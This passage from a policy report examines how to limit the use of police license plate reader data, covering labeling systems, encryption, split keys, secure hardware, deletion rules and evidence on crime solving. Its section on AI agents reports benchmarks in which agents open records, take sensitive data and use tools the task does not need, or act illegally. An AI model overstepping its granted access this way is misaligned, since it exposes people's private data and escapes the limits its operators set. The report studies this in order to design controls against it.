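According to Meta (2024), engineers introduce a new rule by labeling the original data, tracing where it goes, and running the system in a logging mode that reports violations without blocking them. Once they have fixed the violations, they turn on enforcement. A single requirement can take hundreds or thousands of engineers, which a large vendor could probably afford and a city could not.

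The main difficulty is "label creep". If a query touches one labeled table, everything computed from the result inherits the label, and soon engineers can't use harmless data. Meta therefore lets them reclassify a flow by declaring that no restricted information passes through it. Engineers can also override the label the system assigns to a training job. Waye (2025), a Meta engineer who works on the system, lists reclassification among the challenges in the talk *Policy Zones*.

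Policy Zones mostly stops employees who would reuse data carelessly or without knowing where it came from. Meta limits who may create, attach and remove labels, but all of those people work for Meta, and the company writes the list of allowed purposes. The public accounts also come from Meta, and they don't include figures on how many forbidden uses the system has blocked or how often engineers have reclassified data wrongly.

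The bigger problem for police networks is that a label restricts only systems that check it. Washington could label its reads "no immigration use", but a Texas officer's screenshot would not carry the label. Researchers have proposed "sticky policies", which attach the conditions to the data when it moves between organizations, but the recipient's software still has to obey them.

### AI agents that choose what to open

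An officer who searches a database decides what to search for. An officer who uses an AI agent, a language model that can run searches and use other software, may only state a goal and leave the agent to choose which records to open. The agent may then open far more records than the task needs, without anyone intending it.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how often agents break EU law when they get an ordinary request. In the data protection test, the agent works for a car insurer and handles dashcam footage of accidents. It can detect faces, read license plates, pick out voices, or retrieve a customer's location history. One request asks for a summary of a video with the relevant sounds and key times. The agent can do this without identifying anybody, so the run counts as illegal if the agent turns on face or plate detection.

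The researchers wrote 60 requests in six areas of law, including copyright and discrimination, and reworded them to make 600. They ran each request ten times on seven models. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted legally in 55.3 percent of runs, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1 percent. These rates cover all six areas, and the paper gives no separate rate for data protection. They may also overstate the problem, because the insurer instructed the agent to be as comprehensive as possible and not to ask for permission, and because some flagged actions could be lawful in practice, for example under a contract with the customer.

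Three benchmarks measure unnecessary access more directly. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks such as retrieving two lab results and checked whether they took the whole patient record. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) let agents get a missing fact by asking the user, checking a public source or opening a confidential account. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) counted the extra tools agents used, such as one that fetches card details when someone had asked only for a bank balance. The table also includes the results on EU law.

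| What the agent did | Models | How often | What written guidance changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an option counted as illegal in the EU | 7 | 45 to 62 percent of runs | Almost nothing when one model had the text of the law |
| Took sensitive data the task didn't need | 10 | 7 to 52 percent of cases | Fell in all five models tested, but by less than half |
| Opened a confidential account when another source would do | 5 | 30 percent of runs on average | Fell by 1 point, or by 15 points if the sources also had sensitivity labels |
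| Used more tools than the request needed | 7 | 1.2 to 2.4 times the number needed | Fell substantially only with an exact list of permitted tools |

Many of these models are more than a year old, but newer ones don't necessarily do better. The worst result in the last row came from DeepSeek-v4-Pro, released in 2026. More capable models can also be more intrusive. In *PrivacyPeek*, the agents that completed more tasks generally took more data they didn't need.

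The wording of a request also affects how many tools an agent uses. In *OverAct*, agents stayed close to the minimum when a request was precise, but used about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when it was vague. An agent with access to as many databases as Flock's OS Investigate could answer a vague request such as "Find out what you can about this car" with a detailed profile of the owner.

Lahjouji and Colaco argue for enforcing limits outside the model, in software that checks each action and doesn't depend on the model behaving well. An agent looking for a car near one burglary would get access to one camera for one night, and a request for anything else would fail. Several research designs work along these lines:

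- *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) turns each request into a short-lived permission for the agent. The paper notes that this permission doesn't prove that every later use of the data is proper.
- *Purpose IR* (2026) limits what an agent may keep after it finishes a task.
- *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a restriction must also bind any other agents and tools to which the first one passes work.

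Such controls stop an agent from straying from its assigned goal, but a person can still give it a false goal, and the agency that runs the agent can change its permissions. An agent could also help enforce a purpose by reading the case file before each search and withholding the results if nothing in the file concerned the car. Officers would need a way to override its mistakes in an emergency, and a doctored file could fool it, as it could a human auditor.

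### Comparing plates without revealing them

Whoever runs the system can still read records protected by labels and permissions, but encryption can prevent that. One method, private set intersection, lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest.

Suppose a store's cameras have read three plates, and the police are looking for two. Scrambling the plates with a hash function wouldn't hide them, because there are few enough possible plates for the police to scramble every one and compare. So each side uses a secret number. Both sides first turn each of their plates into a number by the same public rule. The store's secret is 3, so it raises each number to the third power, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. The police do the same to their own plates' numbers with their secret, 7.

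| List | Plate | Number | After the owner's secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | KLM-204 | 5 | 24 | 16 |
| Store | RTV-881 | 12 | 11 | **29** |
| Store | BXD-517 | 20 | 21 | 82 |
| Police | RTV-881 | 12 | 38 | **29** |
| Police | QZN-660 | 31 | 92 | 79 |

The store sends 24, 11 and 21 to the police in random order, and the police apply their secret to get 16, 29 and 82. The police send 38 and 92 to the store, which applies its own secret and returns 29 and 79. The order in which the two secrets are applied doesn't matter, so RTV-881 becomes 29 on both lists. The police learn that the store saw RTV-881 and has two other reads, but not whose they are. The store learns only that the police are looking for two plates.

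With numbers this small, anyone could work backwards to the plates. Real systems use numbers so large that there is no known practical way to do so. The store could also attach the time and place of each read in encrypted form, so that only a match unlocks them.

Companies already use related methods. Google's Password Checkup can warn people that their password has leaked without Google learning the password. Using the method for police plate searches is still mostly a research idea. It would stop the police from browsing everyone else's plate reads, and a hacker who intercepted the messages would learn almost nothing. But it would also rule out many searches that police value, since a detective with no plate number couldn't ask for every red pickup near a burglary.

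But private set intersection doesn't limit why a plate is on the list. The arithmetic gives 29 for RTV-881 whether the car is stolen or ICE has added its owner to the "Immigration Violator" file. In one respect oversight gets worse, because the store can no longer see which plates the police are looking for. The police could submit every plate in the state, though the store could refuse a list that was too long.

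Apple ran into this objection in 2021, when it announced plans to check photos people uploaded to iCloud against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. The design used private set intersection, and Apple would have learned about an account's matches only after there were roughly 30. Critics said a government could demand that Apple add other images, such as political ones. Apple said it would refuse, and that every entry on the list would have to come from child safety organizations in at least two countries. It suspended the plan within a month and abandoned it in 2022.

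Cryptographers have designed versions in which an entry can match only if an outside authority has signed it. If a judge had to sign each plate, the police couldn't add one on their own. The control would then be only as good as the judge's review, and whoever appoints the signer could change what gets signed.

### Keys that no one holds alone

A second way to involve an outsider is to encrypt the records and split the key. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published a simple method in 1979. If the key is 42 and a randomly chosen number is 7, adding 7 once, twice and three times gives 49, 56 and 63. A court gets the first number, the police get the second and a state privacy office gets the third. Any two of them can recover the key. The court and the police, for example, subtract 49 from 56 to get 7, then subtract 7 from 49 to get 42. One share alone gives no useful information if the numbers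 are chosen properly, because every possible key would still fit. Modern systems can also decrypt a record jointly without ever putting the key back together.

Cameras could encrypt each hour of reads under a different key. If detectives were investigating a shooting outside a clinic on Tuesday morning, the court would help them unlock only the clinic camera's reads from 8 to 9. The vendor couldn't search the reads or hand them over, and an immigration agent with a cooperative friend in the police would still need the court's help. Unlike a database that checks a declared purpose, a court can ask questions, demand the case file and refuse.

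That review takes time, and no court could consider the hundreds of thousands of searches that reach some agencies' cameras each month, so officials would be tempted to approve requests automatically. The system would also have to check the reads against hotlists before encrypting them, and a vendor that controlled the cameras' software could keep an unencrypted copy.

The United States government tried split keys in the 1990s with the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls while letting investigators with legal authority listen in. Two agencies each held half of every chip's key, but both were in the executive branch, so critics doubted that either would check the other. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the system by attaching false key information to a call. Few people bought phones that used the chip.

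In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014), Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum proposed a system for searching phone records that requires several agencies to cooperate. An FBI investigation of two men who robbed rural banks in Arizona and Colorado inspired the design. The FBI found them by obtaining records of more than 150,000 phone numbers used near several of the banks and looking for one that appeared repeatedly. In the proposed system, phone companies would hand over encrypted lists, and agencies holding separate keys would together reveal only the numbers that appear on every list. The system, which remains a research design, would have revealed the robbers' number and kept the other phones' owners anonymous.

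Luca, the German app whose guest list the Mainz police obtained, was a widely used system with split keys. It encrypted each guest's contact details twice, so reading them took both the restaurant and the local health office. In the Mainz case the encryption worked as designed, but both agreed to unlock the list. A split key enforces a purpose limit only if at least one holder knows the rule and is willing to refuse.

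### Hardware that proves which program is running

Some processors can run a program in a sealed part of memory that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a hash of the program. An outsider who has inspected the program can check that the signed hash matches it before sending any data or keys.

Signal, a messaging app, uses this technology to find out which of a user's contacts have Signal without keeping the user's address book. Since 2024, Apple has used a related approach on the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the software that runs on those servers, and iPhones won't send a request to a server running anything else.

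A state could require the same of plate readers. Only an approved program could open the reads. It could check for stolen cars and missing people and would log every query, but it would have no function for finding a car's usual parking place or matching it to a list from ICE. The state's attorney general could verify remotely that this program was running. On paper, this is the strictest of these controls, because the hardware would stop the vendor, its staff and its police customers from using the reads in ways the program didn't allow.

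In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, examined the public documentation of four systems from Apple, Google and Microsoft, including Apple's private servers. They conclude that evidence of isolation and attestation doesn't show that data is used for the right task. They rated all four systems 1 on a scale from 0 to 3, both for limiting data to what a task needs and for keeping different parts of a person's life separate. They didn't test the products, so the ratings may miss protections the companies haven't described. License plate searches have the same gap, since an approved program for finding missing people would also find a woman whose husband had reported her missing because she left him.

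Programs also need updates, at least to fix security flaws, so someone has to approve each new version. If the vendor's signature is enough, the vendor can add an immigration search, and the chip will correctly attest that the new program is running. A city could require that the state's privacy office and a court also sign each update, or that the vendor publish it weeks in advance. All the signers could still come under pressure, and a legislature could order them to approve an update.

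In 2016 a federal judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of a dead gunman from the San Bernardino shooting. The phone would run only software that Apple had signed, so the FBI wanted Apple to write and sign a version of its software without the limits on guessing the passcode. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never decided whether the government can force a company to sign such software.

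The hardware can fail too. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a server use inexpensive equipment to extract secrets from recent Intel and AMD processors, including keys used for attestation. The attack is difficult for a stranger but easier for the company that owns the servers, which is one of the parties the hardware is supposed to restrain.

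### What happened to Covid contact data

The pandemic provides a rough natural experiment because governments built several contact-tracing systems within months of each other. Singapore's TraceTogether, introduced in March 2020, had phones exchange changing codes over Bluetooth and keep an encrypted record of the codes they received. Health officials asked infected users to upload this record, and the health ministry's central server could turn the codes into phone numbers.

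The government said it would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain it under their ordinary powers, and the government then confirmed that they had done so in a murder investigation. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February that limited police access to investigations of seven categories of serious crime, still a wider use of the data than the government had originally promised.

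Apple and Google built their system without such a central record. Phones again exchanged changing codes, but when someone tested positive and agreed to share the result, their phone uploaded only the keys that had generated its own codes. Every other phone downloaded those keys and checked for matches itself. The server had no record of who had met whom, so the police could not get a list of contacts from it, whatever the law allowed.

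Germany is the better comparison because it had both kinds of system under the same laws. The government's Corona-Warn-App used the Apple–Google design, while many states also paid for Luca, which collected names and phone numbers. The Mainz police couldn't have used the Corona-Warn-App's server to find their witnesses.

The comparison can't show that police left the phone-based system's data alone because of its design. Luca's records gave names and a place, which made them far more useful to a detective than anonymous codes. Few police cases are known, and nobody has a complete count of requests, including those that health offices refused. A warrant for someone's phone could still have reached the codes stored on it. In 2021 the privacy research firm AppCensus found that Android phones were also writing the codes to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read. Apple and Google,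 which are not accountable to voters, could also have changed the design in a software update.

The design also limited what health officials could learn. It could warn people that they had been near an infected person, but officials couldn't use it to find out who those people were or whether an outbreak had started in a particular restaurant. Similarly, a license plate camera that keeps only hotlist matches can't help a detective who hears about a theft the next morning.

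## Does deleting records early work better than restricting their use?

Once every copy of a license plate read has been deleted, nobody can use it for another purpose, whatever a later government or court decides. But someone can change a rule on use while the records still exist. When Congress lifted the confidentiality of the 1940 census in 1942, the Census Bureau still had everyone's answers. If the Bureau had destroyed the names after compiling its tables, the Army would still have had its block counts, but the Secret Service could not have obtained its list of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C.

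Deletion also limits the harm from searches that break no rule. In April 2025, deputies in Brown County, Wisconsin, used Flock license plate readers to find a man with an outstanding warrant. According to the Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, the same search showed his repeated trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal, and deputies cited those trips to justify searching his car for drugs. An auditor would probably have approved the Flock search. If the system had kept plate records for only a few hours, the deputies could still have found his car but would have seen little of his earlier travel.

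Deletion also does not depend on honest auditors. In City Journal, the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers, describe an internal affairs detective in Milwaukee whose job included investigating a colleague's misuse of plate readers. In July 2026 prosecutors charged the detective for 20 searches he had run himself and logged as "test" or "training".

### How much a shorter period removes

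The number of stored reads is the number of daily reads multiplied by the number of days the system keeps them. The table applies this to a network that makes one million reads a day and to one car that passes four of its cameras daily.

| Retention period | Reads in storage | Stored reads of the car | Searches needed to follow the car for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 million | 120 | 13 |
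| 21 days | 21 million | 84 | 18 |
| 7 days | 7 million | 28 | 53 |
| 3 minutes | about 2,100 | usually none | 175,200 |

A day has 1,440 minutes, so the network averages about 694 reads a minute, or 2,083 in three minutes, with more at rush hour and fewer at night. On average, the 30-day database is 14,400 times the size of the three-minute one.

Anyone with access can get around a retention limit by repeating a search before the old records expire and saving the results each time. Under a 30-day rule, an officer could compile a year of someone's movements with 13 searches, few enough to escape notice. Under a seven-day rule it would take 53, and software that looks for repeated searches would be more likely to flag them. Under a three-minute rule, the officer would have to repeat the search every three minutes, day and night.

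Cutting the period from 30 days to 21 achieves much less than cutting it to seven, since three weeks of records show where someone lives, works and worships about as well as a month does. Seven days of records still include one visit to a weekly therapy session, but a single visit doesn't reveal a habit.

The Reason Foundation estimates that Flock's cameras make about 20 billion reads a month. If every customer used Flock's new seven-day retention default, about 4.7 billion reads would be in storage at any time. With a three-minute limit, there would be about 1.4 million.

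### New Hampshire's three-minute rule

The New Hampshire General Court's *Chapter 335* (2007) banned plate scanners, and in 2016 the legislature replaced the ban with strict conditions. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*, police may not record or transmit reads and must destroy them within three minutes so that nobody can recover them. If an alert led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or identified a vehicle in a missing person or wanted broadcast, police may keep that plate's data, but only until the court case is over.

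The ban on transmission matters as much as the deadline. Without it, a department could copy every read to another server within the three minutes, keep the copies, and still comply with the rule. The law also contains an ordinary purpose limit, which lists the permitted uses and bans using or sharing the data for anything else.

In practice, New Hampshire's early deletion of plate reads makes a plate reader a tool for officers on patrol. The New Hampshire General Court's *Number Plate Scanning Device* defines it as a device mounted on a vehicle and operated by an officer, who must confirm a hotlist match before stopping the car. Police in Lincoln and Londonderry began using readers in 2018, according to Atlas of Surveillance, a database of police technology. Officers may use readers to look for vehicles near a recent crime, but a detective will rarely hear about the crime before the reads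 are deleted.

There is little public evidence on whether police obey the rule. Departments must report each year how many readers they have, how many matches the readers made and what came of those matches, but these counts can't show whether the software destroyed everything else. The attorney general may inspect the devices and servers and, after repeated violations, may ask a court to ban an agency from using readers.

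Fixed cameras are a bigger uncertainty because the legal definition covers only readers on vehicles, so it is unclear whether the three-minute rule would apply to a camera on a pole outside a store. *A crowdsourced map flagged Flock cameras in the Upper Valley* (Ebrahimi, 2026) reports that activists had marked cameras in Hanover as plate readers, but the town manager says the town has none and that the law strictly limits their use. In October 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Flock to confirm that it was following state privacy laws. Flock declined to say whether it has cameras collecting data in New Hampshire (Bookman, 2026, *Hassan asks Flock to confirm it's complying with state privacy laws*).

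The rule also covers only license plates. The Concord Monitor found Flock listening devices on poles outside the state prison in Concord, where the corrections department is testing them to detect drones. A spokesperson did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the devices could pick up other loud sounds, such as a car crash.

### What deletion doesn't prevent

Early deletion does not stop live hotlist alerts, because the system compares each plate with the list before deleting the read. If a department turned on ICE's "Immigration Violator" file, a network that deletes reads after three minutes would still alert officers whenever a listed car passed. An officer who added an ex-wife's plate to a local list would learn where she was each time she drove past a camera, and could write it down.

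Deleting a record early also leaves copies of it in place. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Operations Manual* allows staff to export license plate data for an investigation, and the exported copy then follows the department's general retention rules. Deleting the original data would not remove a model trained on it either.

A state's deletion rule also doesn't protect its drivers from cameras in other states. Vermont restricted plate readers years ago, and its police told the legislature that they no longer used them. But *Vermont lawmakers tried to curb license plate surveillance* (Rose, 2026) reports that the police had run more than 100 searches since 2023 for people traveling out of state. Vermont's law predates the national camera network and doesn't mention it, and New Hampshire's law doesn't mention searches of other states' cameras.

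Legislators can change a retention period, and courts can suspend deletion. New Hampshire's 2016 act set a three-minute limit but scheduled the limit's repeal for January 1, 2027. The New Hampshire General Court's *HB 1059* (2026) canceled the repeal on May 28, seven months before it would have taken effect. In May 2025, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing the company wanted them as evidence.

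Even so, such a change can't restore records that have already been deleted. If New Hampshire had let its rule lapse, police could perhaps have started keeping reads in January 2027, but nobody could have searched the reads from 2026.

### Do plate readers help solve crimes?

The more useful old license plate records are to police, the more police lose when those records are deleted. Most studies examine the broader question of whether plate readers help at all.

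Flock Safety's *How many crimes do automated license plate readers (ALPRs) solve anyway* gives the most favorable estimate, attributing 700,000 solved crimes a year to the company's cameras, or 10 percent of all reported crime in the United States. The company surveyed its customers between April and June 2023, combined their answers with FBI data, and used statistical regression to separate the effect of the cameras from other factors. Flock sells the cameras, and the customers it surveyed had already chosen to pay for them. Johnny Nhan, one of the academics who oversaw the study, later told 404 Media that police departments' data were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis.

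The total also looks too high. FBI figures for 2022 imply that police solved roughly 1.2 million of the main violent and property crimes, so the total would mean Flock was involved in more than half of them. The study may have counted other offenses, and "solved with Flock" may include cases that police would have solved anyway.

*An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader Technology* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025) compared crime trends in Atlantic City, New Jersey, before and after police put fixed readers on every road in and out of the island city. Shootings, car thefts and property crime fell, but violent crime overall did not. Police solved a larger share of shootings, though the Reason Foundation notes that this could have been chance. The police had also started another crime-fighting program in the same month, and the study had no comparison city. Sarkos was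 the city's police chief, so he was partly evaluating his own department.

In *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, Koper and Lum (2019) tracked how likely police were to close cases, and how quickly, after Charlotte, North Carolina, installed a large fixed network of license plate readers. According to the Reason Foundation, police seemed to solve more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras, but the difference was no longer distinguishable from chance once the researchers accounted for the kinds of cases.

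The Independent Institute's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2021) is the most negative analysis. It examined 16 years of stolen vehicle figures from Piedmont, a small California city that has used plate readers heavily. It found that fewer than 0.3 percent of hotlist hits produced an investigative lead, and that there was not even a moderate correlation between hits and recovered cars, although the city had spent about $576,000. The publishers, a think tank and the nonprofit Secure Justice, wanted other cities to reject the cameras. A correlation in one city can't show what would have happened without the cameras, and they might still be worthwhile despite the low lead rate if one of the leads solved a murder.

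The strongest evidence comes from a 2026 working paper by Mourtgos and Adams, which compared 216 agencies that had activated Flock cameras with about 1,800 others of similar size. Car theft fell by about 11 percent in the first year, while other property crime did not fall by as much. Police also made arrests in about 16 percent more car theft cases. An increase of that size would raise the share of car thefts solved nationwide from 8.2 percent, the 2023 rate, to about 9.5 percent. Arrests had begun to rise before the cameras were switched on, so the cameras can't explain the whole increase. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) states that the company supplied the installation data but did not fund the research or influence its results.

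The same paper found no detectable increase in the share of stolen cars that police recovered, although recovered cars typically came back about six hours sooner. Yet more than 40 percent of the agencies in a Flock survey said its cameras had helped recover at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. Both findings can be true, because a camera may help find a car that would have turned up anyway. The Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) found that the share of crimes Atlanta police solved had barely changed as the city's camera network grew eightfold, but it did not compare Atlanta with other cities.

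The best-supported benefit, less car theft, probably doesn't depend on keeping records for long. A live alert is enough to catch someone driving a stolen car, and early deletion doesn't affect alerts. But none of these studies separated the effect of alerts from the effect of searching stored reads, or compared different retention periods.

### How old is a read when it proves useful?

Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of how old reads are when they prove useful, although the choice between keeping them for minutes, days or months depends on it. The audit logs record how far back officers searched, but not how old the useful reads were.

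The available evidence consists of police claims and individual cases. In Right Now Oregon's *Eugene police say license plate readers cut stolen car recovery times* (2025), police gave an average recovery time of 15.3 hours, which suggests that the useful reads were less than a day old. They called this 30 percent faster, but it is about two-thirds shorter than the earlier averages they gave, 44 and nearly 50 hours. Illinois State Police told Southern Illinois Now that plate readers had helped identify a participant or witness in 82 percent of the year's interstate shootings. Their director described using reads from immediately before and after the shots. Deleting reads after three minutes would have destroyed most of these, but keeping them for two days might have been long enough.

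Other cases depended on older license plate reads. The Virginia Association of Chiefs of Police's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Success Stories from Virginia* lists cases that a retention limit of eight hours or eight days would have harmed. In one, officers identified a burglar's car with a search four days after the crime. In another, they needed the full 30 days to work out that a trailer thief was switching between fake and stolen plates. Police Magazine's *Serial Rape Investigation Brought to Closure Using 4-Year-Old License Plate Reader Data* (2014) reproduces a vendor's announcement of a case that relied on much older reads. The police chiefs were defending a longer retention period and the vendor was selling its database, so these cases show that old reads can matter but not how often they do.

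Flock Safety's *Why you should embrace automated license plate readers* described 30-day deletion as "only keeping the data for as long as law enforcement needs". The company has since cut its default retention period to seven days, so it is doubtful that anyone had measured how long police needed the data.

Police could keep much of the benefit under a short limit if they could save reads from near the time and place of a known crime. Suppose the network with one million daily reads has 100 cameras, and a detective learns of a shooting the next morning. Saving two hours of reads from the five nearest cameras would preserve about 4,200 reads, while nearly seven million others would expire on schedule. This wouldn't help with a burglary that the owners discover after a three-week vacation, or with a serial rapist whom police link to earlier attacks only years later.

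The Institute for Justice's model bill would keep old license plate reads but require a warrant to see where a car had been more than 24 hours earlier, with exceptions for stolen vehicles and emergencies. The Reason Foundation supports this approach. It would serve the serial rape investigation better than deletion would, and a judge would review the request. But the whole history would stay in storage, and a later legislature could drop the warrant requirement.

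Flock's new default could help researchers learn how many days of records police need, since some agencies will presumably keep records for 30 days while others accept the new default of seven. If researchers can get each agency's settings and the dates they changed, they could compare how many burglaries, robberies and shootings each group solves. They would also need case files to learn how old the decisive plate reads were.
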